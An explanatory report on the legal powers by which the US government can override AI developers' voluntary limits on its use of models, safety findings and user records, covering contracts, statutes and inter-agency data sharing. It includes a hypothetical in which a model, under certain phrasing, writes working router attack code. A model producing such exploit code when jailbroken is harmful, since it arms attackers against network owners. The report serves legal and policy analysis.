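# Legal powers that can override voluntary limits on government use of AI information

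## What limits do AI developers set on government use, and what counts as overriding them?

AI developers are the companies that train large AI models, such as Anthropic with its Claude models and OpenAI with ChatGPT. A government ministry may buy access to a model for its staff, a testing body may examine a new model before its public release, and the police may want one user's records. Developers often attach a purpose limit, a condition that the government may use information or a service only for stated ends, such as defending computer networks but not attacking anyone else's. Most of these conditions are voluntary, meaning that no legislature wrote them, but governments have several legal ways to set them aside or get around them.

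A statute is a law that a legislature passes, such as the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote during the Korean War so that the president could direct private industry for national defence. A regulation is a rule that a government agency writes under powers that a statute gives it. An executive order is a US president's written instruction to the executive branch. A later president can revoke it, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. When time is short, a judge can sometimes grant a temporary restraining order within days.

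The US government currently tests new AI models with their developers' consent. A small unit within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, does the testing. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that the unit had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Officials finished a wider voluntary framework in August 2026, but it was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By November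 the unit had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### What a government may want

Safety findings are what a developer or tester learns about a model's dangerous abilities, failures and weaknesses, or about flaws that the model finds in other software. The US government has demanded them by law before. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported in January 2024 that companies would begin handing over test results under Biden's order. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the order covered training activities, the results of red-teaming (tests in which people attack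 a model to make it fail) and model weights (the numbers, set in training, that make a model behave as it does). An agency that loses access to a model has to stop using it, but its officials still know any findings they have read, such as how an attack works. A purpose limit on findings therefore depends almost wholly on how the recipient behaves afterwards.

Users' conversations and account records raise a different problem, because the people they concern took no part in the agreement between the developer and the government. A government may want these records for reasons unrelated to AI safety, such as learning what a suspect asked a chatbot. The developer makes its promise to its users, usually in a privacy policy. The laws that can override that promise are mostly surveillance laws, which legislators wrote with telephone and internet companies in mind.

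A government may also want access to the same model other customers get, with the same weights and refusal behavior, either to test it or to use it. In this case, a purpose limit restricts what the government may do with the model but does not change the model itself.

The most demanding request is for a changed model or a new technical capability. A government might ask a developer to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain tasks, or to build a way to read messages that the company itself cannot currently read. The FBI asked courts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones, and the United Kingdom has more recently ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data. Such requests require a company to design and build something, and it can object that it does not make what the government wants.

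That objection is harder to apply to AI than to telephones. Rozenshtein separates two demands that the Pentagon might have made of Anthropic during their early 2026 dispute over military uses of Claude: to supply the existing model without the contract's restrictions, or to retrain it. The retrained model looks much more like a new product. But Anthropic could argue that the unrestricted version would be a new product too, because the restrictions are part of the service it sells and it offers the service to nobody without them. According to NIST, developers "frequently" give the testing body models with reduced or removed safeguards. A government lawyer could cite those versions as proof that the product exists, though a developer could answer that supplying a model for testing is very different from offering it for use.

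### What stands behind a limit

The weakest backing for a limit is a public policy, such as a developer's announcement that it will not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance. The developer can change the policy at any time, and a government that has not signed an agreement has made no commitment to follow it. The policy has practical force only while the developer can withhold what the government wants. Developers also write usage policies, which set rules for what customers may do with a model and bind a customer once a contract incorporates them.

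In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a testing agreement in the form of a memorandum of understanding, which normally records what two parties intend without giving either one a claim in court if the other breaks it. A memorandum can still matter, because officials usually prefer to keep their word to a company whose help they will need again, and a written text makes a breach easier to point out.

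*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, shows how little legal force voluntary limits can have. Section 3 calls for a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, which implies limits on the purposes for which the government may use it. The order also says that section 3 does not authorize a compulsory licensing scheme. But under section 5, the order creates no right enforceable against the United States and leaves agencies' existing legal authorities intact. Joining the framework therefore does not protect a developer from compulsory powers. A developer that wants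 a use restriction a judge will enforce needs another source for it, most obviously a separate contract.

A contract term binds the government, at least in principle. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Rozenshtein notes that the Pentagon originally agreed to this. But a court might do less about a breach by the government than about one by a private customer, because governments have protections in contract disputes that private customers do not.

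A statute is the strongest backing of the four. It limits officials whether or not they agreed to it, and they cannot waive it; the legislature has to amend it. A regulation made under a statute can protect a company in a similar way, but it often lets the government make exceptions. Under the Defense Production Act rules, for example, a company must generally accept a rated order, which is a government order, and fill it before other customers' orders. The company may reject the order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. However, the Commerce Department can direct otherwise, so much of this protection depends on the government.

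Almost no statutes governed military AI at the time of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein argued in February 2026 that Congress had set no substantive rules, and that Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if it had. On that view, developers have been using contracts to set limits that Congress has not.

### A report "for defensive use only"

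An invented case makes it easier to compare the powers. A developer discovers that its model, when users phrase a request in a certain way, will write working attack code for a common make of office router. It sends a report to a civilian testing body and marks the cover "for defensive use only". The report contains:

- a conclusion, on one page: the router software has this flaw, and the model can exploit it;
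- steps to reproduce the result, with the exact prompts and the attack code;
- user logs, which are the conversations of a dozen customers who hit on the phrasing, together with their account details.

The conclusion is mostly useful to defenders, who can warn the manufacturer and get the flaw fixed. A tester needs the steps to check that a repair works, but an intelligence service could also use them to break into foreign networks. The logs help testers see how ordinary users run into the problem, but they would also help an investigator identify those users.

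The June 2026 order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for real reports of this kind, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies. The clearinghouse would validate software flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. The Treasury had to consult the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. The NSA protects sensitive American systems and also spies on foreign ones, so it could have both a defensive and an offensive interest in the router steps.

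The word "defensive" on the cover is also ambiguous. Many people would call it defensive to trace a customer who used the attack code against a hospital, including some who would be alarmed to see the same logs in a general police database. An official could also consider it defensive to break into a hostile server to stop an attack in progress, and not feel that he was breaking any promise. The force of the four words also depends on where else they appear. They are a request if they appear only on the cover, an undertaking if a testing agreement repeats them, and perhaps an enforceable duty if a contract does.

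### What counts as an override

A government overrides a limit when it uses public power to get or do what the limit rules out, or to penalize the developer for keeping to it. Public power means powers that an ordinary customer lacks, such as legal compulsion, official secrecy, control over other agencies, and the ability to shut a company out of government work. An override can be lawful or unlawful, and a government may defeat a purpose limit while a court is still considering whether it was entitled to use the power.

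| Form of override | What the government does | With the router report |
|---|---|---|
| Compelling production | Orders the developer to hand over information or access that it already has | Demands the full account histories of the dozen customers |
| Compelling work | Orders the developer to build or change something | Demands a version of the model that writes router attacks on request |
| Compelling silence | Forbids the developer to reveal a demand | Stops the developer from warning those customers |
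| Refusing to be bound | Rejects the limit, or insists on a contract without it | Will deal with the developer only if the cover line goes |
| Moving information inside government | Passes on what one agency received, for another use | Sends the steps from the testing body to an intelligence service |
| Punishing refusal | Imposes a cost on a developer that kept its limit | Bars the developer from government work after it withholds the steps |

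These forms of override can combine. A demand for records damages a user's trust more when it comes with a ban on telling the user. A threat of punishment may lead a developer to remove a contract term without being ordered to.

Refusing to be bound by a developer's limits is the doubtful item on the list, since any buyer may decline a seller's terms. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause within 180 days. The clause lets the government use a product for anything the law permits, regardless of the seller's usage policy. Demanding it in a new contract is hard bargaining by a very large customer. It becomes an override when the government has already accepted a limit and then uses its public powers to remove it. Under the clause, only the law limits use, so if the law permits an offensive use of the router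 steps, the government need not consider what the developer intended.

Moving information inside government is the hardest form of override to detect, because it requires no order to the developer, who may never hear of it. NIST explains that under the 2026 agreements, evaluators from across government, not only from the testing body, may take part in testing and may do so in classified settings. Reporting lines can also change. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to two officials there, one of them the National Cyber Director. The next month, ABC News carried an account of CAISSI officials being asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither account describes anyone misusing a developer's findings, but both show a weakness in limits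 that name a recipient without restricting use, because a reorganisation can give more officials access to the findings even if no files leave the agency.

A company that defies a valid order under the Defense Production Act risks criminal penalties, which count as compulsion because they enforce the order. Punishment is when a company that has broken no law is made to suffer for refusing. A supply chain risk designation, an official finding that a supplier endangers government systems, can work this way because it bars the supplier's products from specified government work.

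Threats should also count, although they leave little trace. Writing about the Pentagon, Rozenshtein argued that Hegseth did not have to win in court, only to make the threat credible enough to change what Anthropic did. He quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, who says more generally that officials can sometimes get what they want without invoking the Defense Production Act, because the power is available. A definition that covered only formal orders would miss these cases, which may well be more common than formal orders.

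Plain requests fall outside the definition, but a company can find it hard to tell whether a government request is really optional. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House wanted new OpenAI and Anthropic models to go through American review before the UK's AI Security Institute tested them. Within weeks the administration had dropped its request that developers hold models back from the British testers, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). This was a plain request if developers could have ignored it without penalty, but a company that sells to federal agencies, and that the same administration could designate a supply chain risk, has to guess whether it would be penalized before it answers.

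## What does a limit written into a contract oblige the government to do?

A developer that gets its purpose limit into a signed contract can sue an agency that breaks the limit. If it wins, it usually gets money, long after the breach, and seldom an order that makes the agency stop. To win, it must show that an official with the authority to do so agreed to the limit, in a kind of agreement that a court will enforce.

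### Who agreed, and in what kind of deal

Only an official with actual authority can bind the US government to a promise, whereas a private company is often bound by a salesman who merely appears to have authority. The government official with that authority is usually a contracting officer, whose written warrant sets out how much he or she may commit. Anyone dealing with the government bears the risk that an official lacks authority. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), officials told Idaho farmers that the government would insure their reseeded wheat, although a published regulation excluded it. Drought destroyed the crop, and the Supreme Court held that the government owed the farmers nothing. So a scientist at a testing body who emails a developer that the findings are for defence only has probably not bound the government, unless an official with authority later adopts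 the promise.

Most federal purchases fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts, and AI purchases most often use its rules for commercial products. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that these purchases start from the seller's ordinary terms, including its usage policy. The government can ask for wider rights than other customers get, but the seller has to agree and often wants something in return. Agencies that order through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates master agreements for the whole government, generally cannot override a usage policy that GSA has accepted.

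An "other transaction" is an agreement outside the FAR that agencies use for research, prototypes and some production. In 2025 the Defense Department signed such agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The parties draft the terms from scratch, so they can include a purpose limit sought by the developer or broad rights sought by the agency. Under a third kind of deal, a cooperative research and development agreement, an agency contributes staff or equipment to joint work but pays the company nothing. The statute behind these agreements forbids the agency to disclose its partner's trade secrets, but this is less helpful to a developer that objects to the government's own use of them.

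Sometimes the developer has no contract with the agency covering the use it objects to. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) describes how Claude runs on classified military networks through a system made by the contractor Palantir. In such an arrangement, the purpose limit may appear only in the commercial agreement between the developer and the contractor, and the developer would normally have a claim only against the contractor.

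| Agreement | Source of the purpose limit | Where a claim goes |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | The seller's commercial terms, unless a government clause overrides them | The contracting officer, then a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims |
| Other transaction | Whatever the parties negotiated | The procedure in the agreement, or else probably the Court of Federal Claims |
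| Research agreement | The agreement, plus any statute protecting a partner's secrets | Probably the Court of Federal Claims, if the judge accepts that the parties meant a breach to cost money |
| Memorandum of understanding | A statement of intent | Usually nowhere |

### Why the remedy is usually money

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress consented to contract suits in the Tucker Act of 1887, and claims above $10,000 now go to the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court that mostly awards money. For procurement contracts, the Contract Disputes Act requires the developer to first submit its claim to the contracting officer, who runs the contract for the agency. The developer typically has to keep performing in the meantime, and Tillipman expects a decision months or years after the disputed use. Other transaction agreements fall outside that Act, so a developer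 that did not negotiate a dispute procedure may not have one.

Federal district courts can order agencies to stop breaking the law, but judges have mostly read the Tucker Act as barring such orders when the dispute is really about a contract. A developer can try to base its case on a statute instead. In *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), a maker of radio-navigation equipment sued to stop the Coast Guard from releasing its technical data. The federal appeals court in Washington let the case proceed in district court because the company relied on the Trade Secrets Act rather than its contract. A district court granted Anthropic an injunction in March 2026, but Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes it as blocking the Pentagon's threats and punitive measures, which is different from ordering the Pentagon to keep a contract term.

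### When the government changes the law

The government signs contracts like any other buyer, but it also makes law, and a new law can prevent it from keeping a promise. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, it owes no damages when one of its "public and general" acts obstructs its performance of a particular contract.

In the leading case, *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government was not liable as a contractor for a delay caused by an embargo it had imposed, as sovereign, on all silk freight. In December 1919, a New York buyer named Horowitz bid for surplus silk from an Army salvage board, which agreed to ship it within a day or two of his instructions. He resold the silk in January, paid the balance in February and asked for shipment. But a different government agency, the Railroad Administration, had placed an embargo on sending silk by freight.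 By the time the silk reached New York in March, the price had collapsed and Horowitz's own customer refused it. He sued for his loss of $10,811.84. The Court assumed that he had a valid contract but still dismissed his claim.

Under the unmistakability doctrine, judges will not read a contract as giving up a sovereign power, such as the power to change the law, unless it does so in unmistakable terms. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the doctrine in *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996), which arose from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. The federal insurer of savings banks ("thrifts") could not afford to close all the failing ones, so regulators persuaded healthy thrifts and outside investors to take them over. In return, the buyers could count "supervisory goodwill", roughly the amount by which a failed thrift's debts exceeded its assets, towards the capital they had to hold.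 In 1989 Congress banned the practice. Three thrifts sued, two of which regulators had seized for having too little capital. The Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages.

The seven justices in the majority disagreed about why. Justice Souter and three colleagues thought the unmistakability doctrine did not apply, because the thrifts wanted only money, and paying them left Congress free to regulate. Justice Scalia and two others thought the doctrine applied but that the government's promise was clear enough to satisfy it. The sovereign acts defence also failed. Souter's group reasoned that the contracts had already put the risk of a change in the law on the government. Three of them added that the 1989 statute was not "public and general", as the defence requires, because a substantial effect of it was to release the government from its own bad bargains.

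It is therefore safer for a developer's contract to say that the agency will pay if a change in the law stops it from honouring the limit than to say that the law will never change. The cause of the breach also matters. A statute requiring every civilian agency to share software flaws with the NSA would look a lot like the silk embargo, but a court would probably treat a defense secretary's instruction about his own department's contracts as a contracting party's attempt to get out of a contract it no longer wants.

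### Ending the contract

Ending a contract is often easier for the government than breaching it. Most federal contracts allow termination for convenience, which means the government can end the contract when this suits it, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. It pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit the contractor expected on the remaining work. An agency that dislikes a purpose limit can therefore end the contract fairly cheaply. The same power can reduce the value of a developer's claim for breach, because the government will argue that the developer was never guaranteed future income. Termination does not entitle the agency to keep using the model without the limit.

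A developer may also have a right to terminate the contract. OpenAI says it could end its Pentagon contract if the government violated the terms. Tillipman objects that the forbidden use would already have happened by then. She also cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep using it until a replacement was ready. The obvious candidate would be the power to compel a contract under the Defense Production Act.

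### Patents, data and trade secrets

Intellectual property law usually lets an owner stop unauthorised use, but under a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498, the owner of a patent or copyright cannot get an injunction against the federal government. The owner can only sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The rule also covers a contractor that uses a patent for the government with official consent, so the developer cannot stop the use by suing the contractor.

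The government also acquires rights in technical data that its contractors deliver. It invests about $200 billion a year in research and development, according to *Government Contracts* (Toomey and Zomer, 2024), and expects to use the results. Broadly, the Defense Department's current rules, in its *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, give the department unlimited rights in data developed entirely with government money and narrower rights in data developed at private expense. When both sides paid, it can typically use the data for any government purpose. Commercial software normally comes with the license that other customers get. A developer that sells Claude or ChatGPT off the shelf therefore keeps most of its control, but one that lets the Pentagon pay for red-teaming may have no right to restrict how the government uses the results. Outside commercial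 purchases, the rules have long prescribed the wording of restrictive markings. "For defensive use only" is not one of the prescribed markings, so a contracting officer could challenge that line on the router report and eventually ignore it.

Trade secret law looks more promising for safety findings, because the developer wants to keep them secret. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. But the Act gives the company no right to sue for damages, and it deals with disclosure, so an agency that uses a secret for a new purpose without disclosing it may not violate the Act.

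The closest precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. In 1978 Congress let the agency use one company's data when judging a competitor's application, and publish some of the data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay if it takes them. However, this protected only the data Monsanto had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when a statute expressly guaranteed confidentiality and exclusive use. Monsanto had no such guarantee before 1972, and after 1978 it submitted data knowing the new rules. The Court also refused an injunction, because Monsanto could sue for compensation after a taking. An AI developer's constitutional claim would thus depend heavily on what the government had promised when it received the information.

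### What "any lawful use" does to a limit

Hegseth gave his any-lawful-use order in a January 9, 2026, memorandum to the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He also told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The deadline for adding the clause was July 8, and the department had not released its standard wording by February, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Tillipman thinks the instruction can reasonably be read to cover a model's built-in refusals as well as its seller's terms. An internal memorandum cannot change a signed commercial contract, so the department had to ask for changes, and its dispute with Anthropic began with that request.

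A clause allowing "any lawful use" ties the seller's protection to the law on the day of use. Congress can amend a surveillance statute, the president can rewrite the executive order on intelligence gathering, and the Pentagon can revise its directive on autonomous weapons. Officials can also reinterpret a rule without changing its wording. From 2006, a secret court accepted the government's argument that nearly all American phone records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations. A federal appeals court rejected that reading in 2015, after nine years of collection. A company that had agreed to "any lawful use" in 2005 would have had little basis under its contract to object in 2007, even if its lawyers thought the new reading absurd.

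OpenAI tried to address this problem in the Pentagon agreement it announced in late February 2026. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes", but maintains that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. Tillipman acknowledges in Washington Technology that this would be a real restriction, but she finds limited support for it in the published extracts. The extracts cite the autonomous weapons directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but do not show whether later versions count. Within days, OpenAI announced an amendment saying the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentionally" may still allow surveillance that is a by-product of another task.

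A clause that only repeats existing law still lets the developer sue if the government breaches it. Without that clause in its contract, OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of other people's constitutional rights.

In March 2026, GSA proposed the same rule for civilian purchases in a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Sellers would have granted an irrevocable license to use their systems "for any lawful Government purpose", and the clause would have overridden their commercial terms, as Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* explained. GSA left "lawful Government purpose" undefined, according to Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI*. In June, GSA dropped both the license and a proposed ban on systems refusing requests because of the seller's own policies. The new draft limited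 the government to the purposes and scope of each contract or order, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

GSA issued the final clause in the autumn, effective October 19, 2026. The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's own regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations after public comment. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts, and the government may suspend its use of a model at any time. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause still prevails over a seller's conflicting policies and terms of service. A developer selling to a civilian agency would therefore be wise to write its purpose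 limit into the scope of the order rather than leave it in a usage policy.

### The router report after a breach

Suppose the developer in the earlier example gets "for defensive use only" into an agreement, and an official with authority signs it. The testing body then passes the steps for attacking the router to an intelligence service, which uses them to break into a foreign network. The developer has a decent argument that the government broke its promise. If the agreement is a procurement contract, the developer must first take the claim to the contracting officer. Otherwise, the developer would probably sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

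A developer has to find out about a breach before it can respond to it, and the operation will be classified. Even if a leak reveals the breach, the government can refuse to produce evidence that contains state secrets. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when such secrets prevent a court from resolving a contract dispute, the court should generally leave the parties where they were. If a court did that, a developer seeking damages would get nothing.

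Proving a loss may be harder still. Damages for breach normally put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. If the testing body had kept the steps to itself, the developer would have had the same customers and income as it has now. The developer could claim the fee it would have charged for offensive use, but that fee is hard to establish if it would have refused at any price. Its case is stronger if the attack code leaks and the developer has to pay for emergency repairs, or if a large customer cancels and gives the breach as the reason.

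The developer has a weaker claim over the user logs. If the testing body gives them to the police, most of the harm falls on the dozen customers, who did not sign the agreement. The developer can claim for its own losses, such as subscriptions it can show it lost, but not for the customers' loss of privacy. A trade secret claim over the router flaw also looks weak, because the flaw is in another company's product and the developer earns nothing by keeping it secret. The developer has a better trade secret claim over the prompts that defeat its own model's safeguards, since they show how its product fails.

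An agreed sum payable on breach would avoid some of these problems. But courts enforce such sums only when they are a reasonable forecast of the loss, and federal officials generally may not commit the government to open-ended liabilities. The developer might benefit more from requiring the government to log everyone who receives the report, because the log would at least help reveal a breach.

### Whether the promise still deters

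A contract can change what officials do even if nobody sues. A purpose limit in a signed agreement gives an agency lawyer a reason to tell a colleague no, and a congressional committee or inspector general can later compare the text with what happened. The financial deterrent depends on the kind of agreement. When a contractor wins under the Contract Disputes Act, the agency is supposed to reimburse the Treasury fund that pays the judgment. Agencies have no such duty for most other contract judgments, so breaching an other transaction agreement may cost the responsible agency nothing from its own budget.

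The evidence is mixed on whether reputational pressure makes the government keep a limit. GSA withdrew its any-lawful-purpose license after sellers objected, which suggests that a government that needs suppliers listens to them. OpenAI amended its Pentagon terms after hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter backing Anthropic's position, and a boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. But the pressure changed only the wording of deals, and in OpenAI's case it fell mainly on the seller. Neither case shows that an agency will keep a limit once it has a strong reason to break it. Tillipman warns that if a company can be labeled a supply chain risk for bargaining hard, others will accept whatever terms the government wants.

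She sees more promise in OpenAI's technical controls. OpenAI runs the model on its own cloud and claims "full discretion" over the software that monitors and blocks certain uses. Such software can stop a forbidden use before it happens, which a claim for damages cannot. The published terms do not settle what happens when the software blocks something lawful. It also works only for a service the developer still runs, and the developer has no comparable control over a report it has already handed over.

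## Can information given to one agency be passed to another for a different use?

Once a testing body has a developer's report, another agency may be able to get a copy just by asking, without anyone serving an order on the developer or even telling it. The main barrier to the second agency using the report for something else is a statute that forbids it, because the testing body's promise to limit its use is weak protection.

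### Rules that pull information together

Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004, partly because agencies had failed to share what they knew before the September 11 attacks. The U.S. Code's *§ 3024. Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence* gives the Director access to "all national intelligence and intelligence related to the national security" that any federal department collects. The president, other laws, or guidelines that the Director and the attorney general agree on can restrict this access. A developer could argue that the provision does not cover its router report. Intelligence in this statute chiefly means foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and the report is about ordinary office equipment and was volunteered by an American company.

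That argument is much weaker against *Executive Order 12333*, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981 and which still sets the basic rules for American intelligence agencies. Since a 2008 amendment, it has required the heads of all departments to give the Director information, as well as intelligence, that is relevant to national security or that the Director needs to do the job. A working attack on a common router would almost certainly qualify. The order makes exceptions for information excluded by law, by the president, or by the attorney general at the president's direction, but not for information that a department received under a promise.

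Executive Order 12333 also restricts what intelligence agencies may collect, keep and pass on about "United States persons", a term that covers most American companies as well as citizens. The agencies must follow procedures approved by the attorney general. These procedures would matter more for the customers' names in the router report than for the attack steps, which describe a machine.

*EO 14243* (Trump, 2025), issued on March 20, 2025, directed agency heads to give federal officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, data and computer systems. The stated purpose is to find and eliminate waste, fraud and abuse. The access includes sharing and merging unclassified records between agencies, according to *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (White House, 2025). Agencies must comply only as far as the law allows. The order's definition of an agency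 excludes the Executive Office of the President, so White House offices do not have to open their own files.

An intelligence service that wanted the router steps for spying could not honestly rely on an order about waste and fraud. The user logs are more exposed, because if one of the dozen customers had also asked the model for help with a false benefits claim, an official could describe a search of the logs as a fraud inquiry. The order also told agencies to rescind internal guidance that blocks such sharing, so a testing body's own rule against it might not last. The watchdog group POGO argues that the order helps with deportations and weakens privacy. A later president could revoke the order unless Congress writes it into statute, as the U.S. House bill *H.R. 6749* (2025) would do.

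### Whether one agency's promise binds another

A contracting officer signs for the United States, not just one agency, so a developer with a valid contract could argue that misuse by the NSA is a breach by the whole government. The developer would usually recover only money. A memorandum of understanding gives the developer a weaker argument, because the head of a civilian testing body has no authority over a defence or intelligence agency, and "we" in a promise about how a report will be used most naturally means the body that made the promise.

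Another agency may get the information without any transfer, because evaluators from other agencies can take part in the tests. An NSA analyst who learned the router steps during a test would know them first-hand, and the developer would have to show that the promise covered everyone who took part.

When two agencies disagree about a promise, they can seldom sue each other, so someone senior to both decides. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) describes an example found in the government's archives. The Bureau of Mines, part of the Interior Department, collected figures from oil companies on voluntary forms. A company could tick a box to keep its figures confidential, although the form still allowed disclosure to defense agencies. In January 1957, during the Suez crisis, American gasoline prices rose sharply. The next month, Attorney General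 Herbert Brownell asked Interior for all its petroleum files for a price-fixing investigation.

The bureau's director, Marling Ankeny, objected that companies would stop answering, and Interior refused. Brownell, one of President Eisenhower's closest advisers, asked again that summer, and on September 5 Interior gave in over Ankeny's protests. Officials at the Bureau of the Budget, who thought it was their job to supervise this kind of sharing, didn't step in until August 1958 and gave up three months later. One of them, Peyton Stapp, noted that the Trade Secrets Act had "presumably protected" the companies and added that "the fewer people who know about this Interior case the better."

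The Justice Department relied on the Federal Reports Act of 1942, which let an agency pass on confidential information if the recipient had its own power to collect it, backed by criminal penalties. Its lawyers said they met this condition because a grand jury could subpoena the same records. Congress has since loosened the rule, and an agency may now share what it gathers through government forms and surveys whenever this is "not inconsistent with applicable law". Any legal penalties for unlawful disclosure then also apply to the receiving agency's staff, but the rule does not bind them to a purpose limit that rests only on the first agency's promise.

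Officials have sometimes kept such a promise under pressure. In the early 1900s, the commerce secretary ordered the census director to open manufacturers' returns to a bureau that investigated large corporations. The director refused because he had collected them under a pledge of secrecy, and the cabinet took his side, according to the later recollection of the statistician Walter Willcox. He won because of the cabinet's support, which Ankeny did not have fifty years later.

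Investigators may want information more because it was given in confidence. In the 1950s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked the Census Bureau for companies' census returns. Ed Goldfield, a census official, refused, and suggested that the FTC copy the census form and send it out under its own name. The investigators answered that companies would have been more honest with the Census Bureau. A prosecutor could want a developer's frank account of how its model fails, written to help testers, for the same reason.

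### The census in wartime

Goldfield could refuse because a statute protected census returns, whereas no such statute protected the Bureau of Mines' oil figures. The census confidentiality statute had once covered only businesses. In 1910 President Taft proclaimed that the census had nothing to do with army service or law enforcement, but during the First World War officials used individuals' answers to find men who had not registered for the draft. They argued that the proclamation did not have the force of law. Congress extended the statutory protection to individuals in 1929.

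A decade later the FBI proposed opening census answers to the intelligence agencies. The census director, William Lane Austin, fought it, and President Roosevelt agreed not to send the proposal to Congress. After the 1940 election the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J. C. Capt, proposed a similar measure within days of his confirmation, but it stalled in a House committee until the United States entered the war. In March 1942 Congress passed it as section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act. The section allowed the commerce secretary to give any record in his department to any agency whose head asked for it in writing "for use in connection with the conduct of the war".

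Agencies made at least 31 requests for information in the first 96 days after Roosevelt issued the rules for such requests. Anderson and Seltzer documented nine episodes involving business data between 1942 and 1945. Some had an obvious link to the war, such as the War Production Board's request for industrial data. But the Treasury wanted the addresses of hat shops, shoe shops and other retailers so that it could send them posters for war bonds. The Commerce Department granted every request except one from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. A trade association had privately collected much of the data in that request, and the department feared the industry would criticize it for sharing the data.

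On August 4, 1943, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, which the Secret Service wanted for an investigation into threats against Roosevelt. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that the Census Bureau supplied them within seven days. The Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans’ data* (2007) reports that the list had 79 names. The alleged remark that prompted the investigation was 17 months old, and the man said to have made it was in hospital with schizophrenia.

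The release was legal under section 1402, but the bureau denied for decades that it had ever given out names. Anderson and Seltzer proved otherwise in 2007, 64 years after the release. They used memos from the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk because they could find no record in the bureau's own archives. Since a release can stay hidden that long, a developer can hardly count on learning that a testing body forwarded its report.

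Section 1402 lapsed in 1947, and the older statute applied again. When the Munitions Board asked for confidential manufacturing data later that year, the government agreed that the Census Bureau would first need a waiver from each company. So the statute did restrain officials in peacetime, but Congress had set it aside within four months of Pearl Harbor. Congress did something similar after the September 11 attacks, when Section 508 of the 2001 Patriot Act let the Justice Department use confidential records from education surveys to investigate and prosecute terrorism, as *NCES and the Patriot Act* (Seltzer and Anderson) describes.

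A statute can also protect the government's copy of a document but not the company's, which matters for AI developers because they keep copies of their reports. The FTC eventually stopped asking the Census Bureau for companies' returns and subpoenaed the copies that the companies had kept. St. Regis, a paper manufacturer, refused to hand over its copies, and the FTC moved to fine it $100 a day. The Supreme Court sided with the FTC in 1961, and Congress amended the law the following year to protect the copies.

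### The tax data

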